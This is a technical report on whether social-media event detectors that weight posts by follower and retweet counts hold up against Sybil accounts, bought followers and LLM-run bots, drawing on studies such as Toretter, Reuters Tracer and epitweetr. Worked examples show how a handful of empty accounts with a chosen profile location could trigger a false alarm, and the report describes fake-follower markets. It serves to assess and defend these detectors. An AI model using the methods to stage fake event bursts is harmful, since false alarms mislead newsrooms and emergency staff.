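# Event detection weighted by followers and retweets: how well it withstands fake and AI-run accounts

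## Detecting events from social media posts

Event detection means automatically finding real-world events, such as an earthquake, a factory fire or a cluster of measles cases, in a stream of social media posts. People at the scene often post before any reporter or official makes a statement, and a program can check far more posts than the staff of a newsroom or emergency centre could. Most of the research has used Twitter, which became X in 2023. Its posts were short and public, and for many years researchers could collect them for free.

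Anyone can post, and most posts contain nothing of interest, so some detectors give certain posts more weight than others. Two numbers are convenient for this because the platform displays them: how many followers the author has and how many users have retweeted the post. A public count that people take as a sign of importance is an engagement signal, and a detector that gives more weight to posts with higher engagement signals is an engagement-weighted detector. However, followers and retweets can be bought, and language models now let one operator run many accounts that read like different people. Whether the weights still help under those conditions depends first on how the detector uses each post.

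### The stages of a detector

*Event Detection from Social Media Stream* (Li, Chao and colleagues, 2023) defines an event as a real-world occurrence that unfolds over space and time, a wording taken from 1990s research on news wires. It separates detectors with a fixed target, such as one disease or one football match, from detectors for unspecified events, which can rely only on changes in the stream. Both kinds follow roughly the same five stages: collect posts, filter out noise, group the posts that seem to concern the same thing, score each group, and compare the score with a threshold.

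The Reuters news agency built such a system, Reuters Tracer, for its journalists. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) reports how many posts passed each stage in one week of August 2017, which makes the system a good example even though Twitter has changed a lot since.

Tracer collected about 12 million tweets a day, roughly 2% of the total. Half came from a random sample and half from a list of 376 keywords and 4,993 accounts that Reuters journalists had drawn up and ranked by importance and popularity, so an author's prominence mattered even before scoring. Disaster monitoring usually collects tweets by keyword or location, and later stages cannot recover tweets that collection misses. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (Nazer, Xue and colleagues, 2017) notes that keywords catch only a fraction of the relevant tweets and that few tweets carry a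 location.

Next, a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort posts into types, removes spam, advertisements and chit-chat. Tracer's filter removed 78% of the tweets and left 2.6 million a day. Liu and colleagues tuned it to keep doubtful posts, so it lost fewer than 1% of the useful ones. Figures from Nazer and colleagues show why a filter is needed. Of eight million tweets about the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013, 29% were rumours and 51% were general opinions and comments. This kind of filter is good at recognising adverts, but a false report of an explosion looks much like a true one and tends to pass.

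A detector can group the remaining posts by clustering those with similar text, or by finding words whose frequency rises sharply and joining the ones that appear together. According to Li and colleagues, clustering tends to split one event into several groups and to mix up two similar events that happen at the same time, while word-based methods pick up misleading connections between words. Tracer clustered posts, and three similar tweets that matched no existing group were enough to form a new event. One person could easily control that many accounts. On an average day, Tracer made 16,261 groups out of 624,586 tweets.

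Scoring estimates how important a group of posts is. Tracer's score combined the group's topic, the people and places it mentioned, and its size. Other systems use information about the author. A detector by Zhang and colleagues, covered in the survey *Event Detection and Retrieval on Social Media* (2018), gives a word more weight when an influential user posts it, on the assumption that this makes the word more significant.

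The last stage compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm for any group above it. Tracer flagged 6,695 groups a day as potentially newsworthy. Over the same week, Reuters journalists sent 3,360 internal alerts a day and turned 255 of them into stories. A person usually looks at an alarm before anything else happens, but Reuters also sold financial clients a disaster feed of about 101 headlines a day that went out with no human check.

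### Bursts and errors

Suppose a detector counts the posts in each ten-minute period that mention both "fire" and the name of a harbour town. It normally finds about 4, and its alarm threshold is 12. One afternoon it finds 30 and raises an alarm. This sudden rise in posts about one subject above its normal rate is called a burst. The ten minutes are the detection window, the time within which the detector must decide whether to raise an alarm. Windows usually last from minutes to a few hours. A shorter window gives an earlier warning but leaves less time to check who is posting.

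Suppose the town has 20 real fires in a year, and the detector raises 25 alarms, 15 of which correspond to real fires. Precision is the share of alarms that are real events, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. A lower threshold would catch more fires but produce more false alarms. If someone fakes 25 bursts that year and each raises an alarm, recall is still 75%, but only 15 of the 50 alarms are real, so precision drops to 30% and the people on duty have twice as many alarms to check.

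Measured precision depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, used to run a Twitter detector named epitweetr, which compared the number of tweets about a disease in a country with the number over the previous seven days. Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues (2022), in *Epitweetr*, followed it for six weeks in the autumn of 2020. It sent 11,313 alerts. Analysts judged 448 of them worth checking, based on the subject, the place and the most frequent words, and confirmed 334 as real events. Precision was therefore 3.0% for the program alone, counting every alert, and 74.6% for the alerts that analysts chose to check.

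Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of real events. Espinosa and colleagues compared epitweetr with analysts who read Twitter by hand. Together the two methods found 454 confirmed events, of which epitweetr found 334 and the analysts 269. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.66 for Tracer, but they calculated both from 400 groups that Tracer had already formed, so the recall excludes events that Tracer never grouped. In a second test, more relevant to newsrooms, Tracer had picked up about 70% of 2,536 headlines that Reuters, AP and CNN published in one week of 2016. A feed with 10% of all tweets would have raised this to 95%.

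Detectors mostly cannot be compared. Li and colleagues note that different studies used different data, much of it never released, and that one of the public collections holds only tweet IDs, and most of those tweets have since disappeared. Espinosa and colleagues measured epitweetr on Twitter as they found it, without staging an attack.

### Who uses event detectors

Newsrooms use event detection to learn of news sooner. Internal research at Reuters estimated that 10 to 20% of news breaks first on Twitter, and Liu and colleagues report that Tracer was 8 to 60 minutes ahead of other news media on more than 50 major stories. Dataminr, a commercial supplier, says its alerts serve over 1,500 newsrooms, and it sells a separate product to the public sector. According to Nazer and colleagues, the US Geological Survey checks its sensor readings against tweets, which can reveal an earthquake up to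 60 seconds before the sensors do.

The European health agency ECDC monitors social media for signs of outbreaks. After X ended free access to its data in 2023, ECDC retired its tool epitweetr and replaced it with episomer, which collects posts from the smaller network Bluesky. *Internal Procedure on Automated Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence* (Espinosa, 2026) describes how the agency uses it. Episomer collects about 150,000 posts a month that contain chosen keywords and counts them by topic, day and country. When a count is higher than expected from the preceding days, episomer sends an alert, and staff check the matter with official sources. The agency does not publish anything directly from episomer. According to the tool's user documentation, users can lower the alert threshold for each topic, but this causes more false alarms.

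The totals are small once they are spread over dozens of diseases and countries, so a handful of posts can trigger an alert. In the epitweetr study, 49 of the 448 alerts that analysts checked were based on a single tweet, and 24 of these turned out to be real. An agency that ignored single tweets would have missed those 24, but if it takes them seriously, one account can trigger a response. Epitweetr left retweets out of its counts by default and gave followers no weight, although its emails showed what share of the tweets came from trusted users.

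False alarms could be most damaging for emergency managers, the officials who plan for and respond to disasters. The best recent evidence suggests that few of them use automated monitoring of social media. For *Engage and Mobilize!*, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) ran an online survey from March to September 2022, analysed 153 responses, and then interviewed 11 people. They recruited through professional associations, mailing lists and LinkedIn, and volunteers found this way are probably keener on social media than their colleagues. About 47% of the responses came from the United States and 36% from Portugal. Respondents could skip questions, so some results rest on as few as 83 answers.

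Over 75% of respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly. Public communication made up a third of the purposes they named, monitoring during an incident 24%, and continuous monitoring less than 20%. Respondents could choose several purposes and the shares add up to about 100%, so these are probably shares of all answers. If so, the proportion of agencies that monitor incidents is higher than 24%. Over 30% of the answers about tools named Hootsuite or TweetDeck, which are dashboards for reading and posting. Dataminr was one of many other examples.

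Survey respondents most often named a lack of staff or management support (36%) as the main barrier to using social media in emergency operations centres, followed by unverified information or sources (29%). Interviewees' examples of the second problem included posts without a location, exaggeration, and wrong answers to official questions. The two barriers make each other worse, since checking posts takes staff that agencies lack. The survey closed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the worry about unverified posts arose before machine-written ones became easy to produce.

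One volunteer group in the interviews measured its success partly by having more followers than the national civil protection agency, and Purohit and colleagues found that such groups sometimes had to build a large audience before public agencies would work with them. Officials may therefore treat a follower count as a credential even where no software uses it.

### Bots, Sybils and fake followers

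A social bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 estimate that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Many bots are harmless or useful, and some automatically pass on news and disaster information that a crisis monitor wants to see. An LLM-driven account is a social bot whose posts and replies come from a large language model.

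Sybil accounts are accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people. One person with many phones can run thirty of them by hand, without any software. A fake follower is an account that follows another because someone paid or programmed it to. It may be a bot, like those Yang and colleagues describe, or a real person who follows strangers for small payments.

The categories overlap. A thousand LLM-driven accounts that follow one another under one operator are bots, Sybils and fake followers, while an automatic earthquake feed under its own name is only a bot. The distinction matters for defence because a test for automation will flag the earthquake feed but miss a person running many accounts by hand on several phones. A separate clue is coordinated behaviour, in which accounts act together in ways independent users rarely do, such as posting in the same minute. Yang and colleagues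 stress that not all coordinated accounts are automated, and that each may look normal on its own.

How well an engagement-weighted detector withstands fake accounts depends less on their number than on what it costs to move the score. In the harbour town example, if every post counts once, an attacker needs 13 posts within ten minutes to pass the threshold of 12, and to look convincing they should come from 13 different accounts. If the detector instead counts a post from an account with 10,000 followers as five, three such accounts are enough. The weight protects the detector if real followers are so slow and hard to win that those three accounts are harder to get than the 13. But if 10,000 followers for each of three accounts cost less than ten additional believable accounts, the weight makes the attack cheaper. Weighting therefore helps only while the follower or retweet count is harder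 to fake than the post itself. Even then, a witness on the quay with 40 followers counts for a fifth as much as a celebrity who heard about the fire from someone else.

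## How event detectors count and weight posts

### One post, one report

The best-known detector that gives every post the same weight is Toretter, an earthquake alarm for Japan. *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes the system, which emailed subscribers when people on Twitter reported shaking. Much later work builds on the paper, which had more than 5,030 citations when the conference committee IW3C2 honoured it (*Seoul Test of Time Award*, 2022).

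Toretter searched Twitter every three seconds for the words "earthquake" and "shaking". Many of the tweets it found were about something else, such as a conference on earthquakes or someone shaking hands with the boss, so a classifier trained with 597 genuine reports sorted them. The most useful clues for "earthquake" were the length of the tweet and the position of the search word, probably because startled people write very little. Roughly 65% of the tweets the classifier accepted were genuine reports, so Sakaki and colleagues put the chance that any one report is false at 0.35.

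They then treated each user as a sensor. If every report has a 0.35 chance of being false, and the errors have nothing to do with one another, the chance that n reports are all false is 0.35 multiplied by itself n times. The probability that an earthquake has happened is therefore

P = 1 − 0.35ⁿ

Two reports give 87.8%, three give 95.7% and five give 99.5%. Toretter raised an alarm above 95%, so three reports were enough.

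Another version of the formula includes reports that are expected but not yet sent. In the data, the number of new reports fell off exponentially after an earthquake, at a rate λ of 0.34 per time step. If n₀ people report at the start, the expected total after t steps is n₀(1 − e^(−λ(t+1))) / (1 − e^(−λ)), which replaces n. Two reports at the start lead to an expected 3.4 after one step, which is over the threshold. With a single report at the start, the expected total passes the threshold after five steps. Read literally, the formula can raise an alarm by counting reports that nobody has sent yet.

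Over two months in 2009, Toretter detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that reached at least 3 on the Japanese intensity scale, a level that most people indoors can feel. It usually emailed subscribers within a minute, while the official announcement took six minutes on average to reach television. Sakaki and colleagues do not report how many false alarms subscribers received, so Toretter's precision is unknown. The alarms relied on few posts. Ten earthquakes that they list in detail drew between 3 and 52 tweets each in the first ten minutes.

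### When reports are not independent

Multiplying the 0.35s is correct only if the errors in the reports are independent. Sakaki and colleagues recognised that they might not be, since users can repeat what others have posted. To check, they assumed that news had passed from one user to another whenever the second followed the first and tweeted about the same subject soon afterwards. They found very little of this for earthquakes and typhoons, but a lot for the release of a new Nintendo game. They concluded that independence was a fair assumption for events like earthquakes, which people across a whole region feel at once. It is a much worse assumption for a fire in a harbour town, which people on a few streets can see and everyone else hears about.

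The check covered honest users who copy each other, so it doesn't apply to Sybil accounts. If one person runs five accounts and all five report an earthquake, the reports are either all true or all false. The formula gives a 99.5% probability that the earthquake happened, but even if this person were as reliable as the average user, there would be a 35% chance that the reports were false. Someone who uses five accounts to report one earthquake is presumably less reliable than average.

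Fewer than five accounts may be enough, because the published algorithm processes tweets and has no step that combines several from the same user. In one month the classifier accepted 6,291 tweets from 4,218 users, so some users posted more than once, though not necessarily about the same earthquake.

An earthquake hoax could not last long, because seismometers show within minutes whether an earthquake happened. Rumours of a riot or a chemical leak are harder to disprove, because no such instrument exists for them.

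### What a weight should measure

The same formula gives an idea of how a good weight would work. Each ordinary report multiplies the remaining doubt by 0.35, so three reports leave 4.3%. One report from an account that is wrong only 5% of the time leaves 5%, so it would be reasonable to count it as nearly three posts. An account that is wrong 90% of the time should count for almost nothing. Weights are therefore justified if they reflect how often each account is right and the accounts are still independent of one another.

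Followers and retweets measure attention rather than accuracy. A follower count is the size of the audience an account has built up over years, on any subject. A retweet count measures the response to one post, and people retweet jokes and rumours as well as news. Weighting posts by either count assumes that posts with more attention are more likely to be accurate.

Phuvipadawat and Murata (2010), in *Breaking News Detection and Tracking in Twitter*, described an early detector of this kind, published the same year as Toretter. It grouped similar tweets and ranked the groups by popularity and reliability. Because short messages share few words, it gave extra weight to proper nouns when comparing texts. According to Zubiaga (2018), in *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering*, the data combined a general stream with tweets that carried the hashtag #breakingnews. The hashtagged tweets leaned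 towards posts whose authors wanted them to be seen as news.

Their application, Hotstream, let users browse the stories and see who had posted first. Errors in this kind of ranking do fairly little harm, because a story ranked too low is still on the list and a reader who doubts the top story can look at the person who started it.

Retweets can also replace the count of posts. *Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails* (2014) describes a tool for finding out when a story broke. It divides time into ten-minute intervals and adds up the retweets received by all the tweets written in each. One tweet with 1,000 retweets therefore makes an interval more active than 100 tweets with one retweet each. The total includes retweets that arrive after the interval has ended. This is sensible for someone who investigates a rumour the next day, but a live detector has only the retweets received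 so far, and nearly every post has none when a warning would be most useful.

### A weighted detector step by step

Rahimizadeh and Shayegan (2020), in *Event Detection in Twitter by Weighting Tweet's Features*, turned ranking into a yes-or-no decision. They argue that users with many followers usually publish accurate information and spread it faster, that a heavily retweeted post probably contains something important, and that people near an event learn of it sooner. They offer no evidence for the first claim, and a large audience would spread a false report just as fast.

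The researchers took the 50 most frequent words from about 150,000 Persian tweets and collected 600,000 tweets that contained them. These came from six days between July 2019 and January 2020, including the days of General Soleimani's assassination and the Ukrainian airliner crash near Tehran. Because a new tweet has few retweets, they later updated the counts from Twitter. They do not say how long they waited, so it is unclear how early the detector could have worked on a live stream.

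The weights for followers and retweets were set using information gain on about 250,000 tweets labelled as event or non-event. Information gain measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tweets concern events. The uncertainty is then one bit, as for a coin toss. If 300 of the 500 tweets from larger accounts concern events, and 200 of the 500 from smaller accounts do, knowing the size of the account reduces the uncertainty to 0.971 bits, a gain of 0.029 bits.

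This way of choosing a weight has two weaknesses. First, the gain shows that a feature is informative but not in which direction. It would be the same 0.029 if the figures were reversed and smaller accounts posted most of the event tweets, yet the detector always gives more weight to larger accounts. Second, the labels record only whether a tweet is about an event, not whether it is true.

**Cleaning and grouping.** They removed web addresses from the text and discarded every tweet that mentioned another user. The rest of the grouping came from a detector that Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *From Tweets to Events*, had designed for crises, and which Rahimizadeh and Shayegan used in its 2015 version. It compares two tweets by compressing them, as a computer does with a zip file:

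D(x, y) = C(xy) / (C(x) + C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of tweet x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of the two tweets joined. Repeated text compresses well, so two identical tweets have a distance of little more than 0.5, while two unrelated tweets have a distance close to 1. Each new tweet joins an existing group if the distance is below a threshold, and otherwise starts a new one. Kumar and colleagues chose the method because it copes with slang and misspellings without needing a dictionary. It also groups copied posts more reliably than any others, which helps anyone who posts the same message from many accounts.

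A group stays active for as long as new tweets keep arriving at about the expected rate.

The detector compares the location in the author's profile with any place named in the tweet or its hashtags. It adds 0.25 for each match in continent, country, state and city, so a perfect match scores 1.

Follower counts run from zero to many millions, so Rahimizadeh and Shayegan put them on a common scale by min-max normalisation, which subtracts the smallest count in the data from each count and divides the result by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The smallest count becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. They normalised retweet counts the same way.

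**Scoring the group.** The last step adds everything up over all the posts in a group:

Score = Σ (W₁ × followers + W₂ × retweets + location match)

W₁ and W₂ are weights, and the follower and retweet counts are normalised. If the score is above a threshold, the group counts as an event. They found this threshold by trial and error, and say they based the formula on Phuvipadawat and Murata's work, so popularity and reliability in that older system probably correspond to retweets and followers here.

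### Did the weights improve detection?

Rahimizadeh and Shayegan report that their detector was on average 31% more precise than the method they started from, and 27% faster. They attribute the gain in precision to removing web addresses and discarding tweets that mention other users, rather than to weighting. Links share a common format, which had caused the older method to group unrelated tweets, and most tweets with mentions were noise.

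The study did not run the detector on the same cleaned tweets with and without weighting, so the reported gain does not show whether the weights helped a lot, did nothing or did some harm. It also did not test followers, retweets and location separately.

Their explanation is also incomplete, because tweets with mentions made up only 3.4% of a day's tweets on average, a small share to account for such a large improvement. Some days had many more, and a few noisy groups could matter when there are few events to find. Still, removing web addresses may have caused most of the improvement, and that step has nothing to do with who posted.

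The test was small, with only 11 events in the table of results. The new detector found all of them, while the older one found nine. The two extra events were a national broadcasting day and a set of 2,533 development projects in the province of Sistan and Baluchestan, which appeared under its own hashtag. Neither is much like an emergency. Rahimizadeh and Shayegan conclude that the detector can find all events, including less important ones. But they do not explain how they compiled the list of real events, and an event missing from that list would not have counted against the detector.

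Discarding tweets with mentions can remove calls for help in a crisis, since someone trapped by a flood may well tag the fire service's account.

### A worked example

Rahimizadeh and Shayegan do not discuss fake accounts or give the values of their weights and threshold. The analysis below is independent and uses their formula with invented numbers. The follower weight is 0.4, the retweet weight is 0.6 and the threshold is 3.5. The smallest follower and retweet counts are zero, the largest account has 100,000 followers, and the most popular post has 1,000 retweets.

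A fire breaks out in the harbour town, and the detector groups together four posts that name the town. The witness and the local newspaper list the town in their profiles. The television channel lists the capital, which is in the same country but a different state, and the fourth user lists no location.

| Post | Followers | Retweets | Follower part | Retweet part | Location part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
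| Witness on the quay | 40 | 20 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 1.000 | 1.012 |
| Local newspaper | 10,000 | 200 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 1.000 | 1.160 |
| National television channel | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| User without a location | 500 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Whole group | | | 0.442 | 0.732 | 2.500 | 3.674 |

The score is above 3.5, so the detector raises an alarm. More than two thirds of it comes from location.

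Now suppose there is no fire, and someone opens four new accounts, writes the name of the town in each profile and posts one similar message from each. The accounts have no followers or retweets. Each post scores 1 for location, so the total is 4.0, which is higher than the real fire's score, even though that included a newspaper and a television channel. Although the accounts cost something, adding the location is free because users can type anything in the profile field.

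This does not depend much on the invented weights. Information gain about a yes-or-no label cannot exceed one bit, so if Rahimizadeh and Shayegan used the gains directly as weights, W₁ is at most 1. The account with the most followers in the collection then cannot get more weight from its followers than a new account gets from typing the right town. With a gain like the 0.029 in the earlier example, location would count for over 30 times as much as the largest possible following.

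Judging a user's location from their profile is unreliable even without attackers, since people move and travel. Zubiaga describes an alternative by Wei and colleagues, who estimated users' locations from those of their friends and detected local news better than with Twitter's own location data. With this method, an attacker would at least have to build up connections in the town.

**There is no limit on how many posts can add to the score.** The score is a sum of parts that are never negative, so each additional post either raises it or leaves it unchanged. One account that posts four times raises the score as much as four accounts that post once each. A hundred people who write "Iran" in their profiles and chat about Tehran add at least 50 points from location alone. A post that denies the fire raises the score like any other post if its wording is close enough to join the group.

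Unlike the burst detector for the harbour town, the formula also doesn't compare a group's activity with a normal rate. A group's score grows as long as the group stays active, so a subject that people discuss steadily all day can pass the threshold without a burst.

**One very large account changes everybody's score.** Suppose a footballer with 10 million followers posts about a match on the same day. The largest follower count in the data is now 10 million, so the television channel's normalised count drops from 1 to 0.01. The follower part for the whole fire group falls from 0.442 to 0.004, and the group's score falls to 3.24. This is below the threshold, so the detector misses the fire, although none of the four posts about it has changed. If the data also includes a joke with 50,000 retweets, the retweet part shrinks to 0.015 and the score to 2.52, almost all of which comes from location.

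Follower counts on real platforms are very uneven, so something like this is likely to happen in any large collection. In practice the detector would then be counting posts and checking profiles, and followers would make hardly any difference, so buying them would be a waste of money. With the footballer in the data, 10,000 extra followers add 0.0004 to a post's score, while one more empty account with the right town in its profile adds 1.

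The paper does not specify whether the smallest and largest values come from posts across all six days, from one day or from each group separately. If each group had its own maximum, then in a group of newcomers where the largest account had 50 followers, that account would get the full follower score. On a live stream, the day's maximum is not known until the day is over, and a threshold chosen by trial and error on old data may not suit the next day's scale.

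**Without the location part, large accounts dominate the score.** If the detector used only followers and retweets, and the footballer were not in the group, the group in the table would score 1.174. The television channel would contribute 1.0 of this, or 85%, and the witness, who knew first, would contribute 0.012. The detector would mostly respond only after a large account posted, which is late, since the channel's editors would already have found the story. It would also depend heavily on that one account being right.

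Total follower count may be the wrong number to weight posts by. Zubiaga describes a study of the Occupy Wall Street protests whose classifier looked for users who were present, fewer than 5% of the total. It used several signals, including how much an account's following grew during the event, and found 68% of those users on average. Follower growth during an event is at least related to that event, whereas a footballer's 10 million followers have nothing to do with a fire. However, buying followers in bulk would also produce a sudden jump.

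### Counting different authors

The detector that Rahimizadeh and Shayegan modified had a safeguard that is missing from their description. Kumar and colleagues did not look at the size of an account at all. They required the posts in a group to come from many different users, on the grounds that a diverse crowd makes a report more credible, and they measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ (nᵤ / n) log(nᵤ / n)

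Here n is the number of tweets in the group and nᵤ is the number from user u. If one account writes every tweet, H is zero no matter how many there are. If everyone posts once, H is the logarithm of the number of users, the highest value possible for a group of that size. A group became an event when H reached a threshold. Rahimizadeh and Shayegan mention that Cui and colleagues (2012) used a similar measure, the entropy of authorship, to sort hashtags.

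The 2020 detector uses the weighted score at this step, so one account posting repeatedly can pass the test, which was impossible under the old one.

An entropy threshold does not stop Sybil accounts, because entropy is calculated over accounts, not people. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold at 5 for a collection of tweets about earthquakes but do not give the base of the logarithm. An attacker needs 32 accounts that post once each if the base is 2, or 149 if the logarithm is natural. Fake accounts that all post equally often get the highest possible entropy for their number, while a real crowd of the same size scores lower because some people post ten times and others once.

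The requirement kept out much of the noise. On the earthquake collection, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77, against 0.64 for an earlier method. On a random sample of 4.2 million tweets from April 2013, with the threshold raised to 6.3, it found 167 events. Several concerned the Boston Marathon bombing, but others were conversations among fans of Justin Bieber, who are numerous and diverse but had not witnessed an event.

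A strict threshold also misses real events in places with few users. Kumar and colleagues checked the earthquake collection against eight major earthquakes and listed matching events for six. The two without a match had the fewest tweets, 880 and 465 on the day. One of them, on the India-Nepal border in September 2011, killed 111 people.

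## How follower counts are inflated and what fake engagement costs

### What a follower count measures

A follower count is the number of accounts that follow a user. It does not show how many of those followers still use the platform, read the user's posts or find them reliable. Detectors that weight posts by followers are built on the assumption that a larger audience at least tends to come with a stronger response.

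Cha, Haddadi and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*, tested that assumption on almost the whole network. In August 2009 Twitter let them collect data on 54,981,152 accounts, with nearly two billion follow links and more than 1.7 billion tweets. They ignored private accounts and users with fewer than ten tweets, which left about 6.2 million active users. For each one they counted followers, retweets and mentions.

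They ranked the users by each count and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (N³ − N)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of user i in two rankings, and N is the number of users. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. If three users rank 1, 2, 3 by followers and 2, 1, 3 by retweets, the squared differences sum to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

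| Rankings compared | All active users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and retweets | 0.549 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.638 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.605 |

Cha and colleagues attribute the fairly strong correlations in the first column to ties at the bottom of the rankings. Millions of users have hardly any followers and no retweets or mentions, so they share the last places in every ranking. Among the top 10% of users by followers, follower count was only weakly related to how often a user was retweeted, though retweets and mentions were still correlated.

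Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, because users chosen for having many followers vary less in follower count, which weakens any correlation with it. Selection probably does not explain all of the drop, since Cha and colleagues got similar results when they picked the top users by retweets or mentions instead.

The lists of the top 20 users by each count shared only two names, Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy. Celebrities, politicians and news outlets had the most followers, while news sites and services that collect links had the most retweets. Cha and colleagues call this the "million follower fallacy", a phrase they took from a writer named Avnit, who pointed out that some people follow others back out of politeness and that many do not read everything they receive.

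This is awkward for an engagement-weighted detector, which gives noticeable extra weight only to accounts with many followers, the group in which follower count predicted retweets worst. When Cha and colleagues divided each user's retweets by their number of tweets, local opinion leaders ranked highest. They did not adopt this measure because it no longer ranked the most retweeted users highly, but for a local event such as a fire in a harbour town, local opinion leaders are probably the better guide.

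The data are from 2009, when Twitter showed posts in chronological order and people typed retweets by hand, so the figures may differ today. The study did not look for bought followers, so the weak correlations cannot be attributed to them.

### Where bought followers come from

Some sellers create accounts in bulk and have them follow whoever pays. Others use real people's accounts, and *Follow the Green* (Stringhini, Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes how they get access. A user who wants more followers signs up for a free service and either gives the seller the account's password or authorises an app to act for the account. The seller then uses the account to follow paying customers, to follow other free members so that they all gain a few followers, and to post adverts that bring in more members. When Twitter blocked such an app, sellers created a new one and authorised it with the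 passwords they already had.

Stringhini and colleagues count these accounts as hijacked and call their owners victims, although some sellers did tell members what would happen. In a milder form of exchange, members of a group agree to follow one another without handing over their passwords.

To study the market, the researchers bought followers for six new accounts and registered 180 others as free members. They identified 69,222 accounts that sellers used as followers and 2,909 likely customers. They then searched a 10% sample of all public tweets from January to May 2013 for adverts that the sellers had posted through members' accounts, and found them on 740,506 accounts.

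Real accounts are harder for a platform to suspend, because their owners complain. During April 2013 Twitter suspended 31% of the followers from the one seller in the study that apparently used mass-made accounts, and 8% to 23% of those from the four that used members' accounts. Real accounts also come with friends, a history and genuine posts, so a search for automated accounts may not find them.

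Mass-made accounts could also pass at least simple checks. For *Fame for sale*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015) ordered 3,000 followers in April 2013 from three websites they had found with an ordinary web search. Two sites delivered more than promised. Twitter suspended 155 accounts from the third almost at once, which left 3,351 to study. For comparison, they collected 1,950 human accounts. Of these, 469 belonged to volunteers who had solved a puzzle meant to keep out software, and two sociologists had checked the other 1,481 by hand.

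On average, the fake followers followed about as many accounts as the humans did (451 against 466, calculated from the totals for two samples of equal size), but they had only 18 followers, compared with 916 for the humans. The human sample consisted mostly of politically active Italians, so the gap between fake followers and average users was probably smaller. A detector that weights posts by follower count does not account for this difference because it counts every follower equally.

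Cresci and colleagues tested rules that bloggers and marketing firms had published for spotting fake followers. The most detailed was a points system with 22 criteria, such as having a name, a photo, a biography, at least 30 followers and at least 50 tweets. It classed 2,889 of the 3,351 bought followers (86%) as human and only 185 as bots. A classifier that the researchers trained on their own data classified more than 95% of accounts correctly. Such classifiers use follower numbers among other clues.

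### Traces that a purchase leaves

Stringhini and colleagues also recorded the follower lists of buyers and ordinary users every hour from January to May 2013. About 20% of buyers gained 50 or more followers in one hour at least once, compared with 0.4% of ordinary accounts that had over 100 followers. Buyers then steadily lost followers, because people whose accounts a seller had used found strangers in their feeds and unfollowed them. About 70% of buyers lost more than 100 followers during the study.

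A classifier that watched these ups and downs for a week recognised 98.4% of the customers and wrongly flagged only two of 10,000 ordinary accounts. One was a foreign news site that had gained many followers in several sudden jumps. This kind of mistake matters in a crisis, when many people start following whoever is reporting from the scene.

Among two million accounts that the researchers had not labelled, the classifier flagged 684 as customers within two weeks. A week later, Twitter had suspended two of them.

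Sellers can make the jump in followers less obvious by delivering them slowly. Some advertised in 2013 that 3,000 followers might take up to a month. For *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), researchers bought 50 stars for each of 25 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. These stars also arrived gradually, over a few days, plausibly to avoid GitHub's automatic checks. Slow delivery hid the jump but not the origin of the accounts, which were all created around 20 April 2023, about three weeks before the purchase.

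A pattern in delivery or in creation dates is useful to someone who can study an account for a week, but a detector with a ten-minute window would need the result in advance for every account that might post.

### What followers and retweets have cost

Fake followers were cheap from the start and became cheaper. In 2012 a thousand cost about $20 to $100, according to *Poultry Markets*, an early study of the trade. In 2013 Stringhini and colleagues found prices of $40 to $216 for ten thousand, or roughly $4 to $22 per thousand, and Cresci and colleagues paid between $13 and $19 per thousand. *Followers or Phantoms* (2014) puts the lowest price at $2 per thousand. These figures mix bulk prices, single purchases and the cheapest offers found, so they are better evidence that prices fell than of how much they fell.

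Four of the sellers that Stringhini and colleagues list offered both followers and retweets, and they charged between 15 and 85 times as much for a retweet as for a follower. If the ratio still holds, retweets are the more expensive part of a detector's score to fake. They also have to be bought again for each new post, whereas a follower counts towards everything the account posts later.

Some customers hope that bought popularity will attract real popularity, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Stringhini and colleagues looked up the customers they had detected on Klout, a service that scored users' influence from followers, mentions and retweets. About half scored below 45, the median for all Twitter accounts, so the purchases had not made them influential. The GitHub experiment found that the extra stars had little or no effect on downloads of the software. But teenagers in another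 experiment were more likely to like a photo that already appeared to have many likes, even if it showed something risky such as smoking.

That experiment appears in Al Bayan's *سوق الشعبية الوهمية.. 58 ألف عملية شراء لمتابعين مزيفين* (2026), an article in an Emirati newspaper with 58,000 purchases of fake followers in its headline. The figure comes from a case that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought against a single seller, which had filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and closed in 2018. The law firm Paul Weiss (2019) discussed the settlement. The figure is therefore a minimum for one company some years ago, not an estimate of the market in 2026.

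The case shows how sellers reuse accounts. According to an NYU blog post, the company kept an estimated 3.5 million automated accounts, thousands of which used the personal details of real people unconnected to it. The New York Times found that it had supplied more than 200 million followers, so each account followed more than 50 paying customers on average. The owner agreed to a $2.5 million fine but had to pay only $250,000.

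Bought followers also distort which tweets a platform highlights. *The Follower Count Fallacy*, a study of accounts with manipulated follower counts, lists the "top tweets" that Twitter shows during an event among the affected features. A detector that collects only those tweets would inherit the distortion even if it ignored follower counts itself.

### What an account costs now

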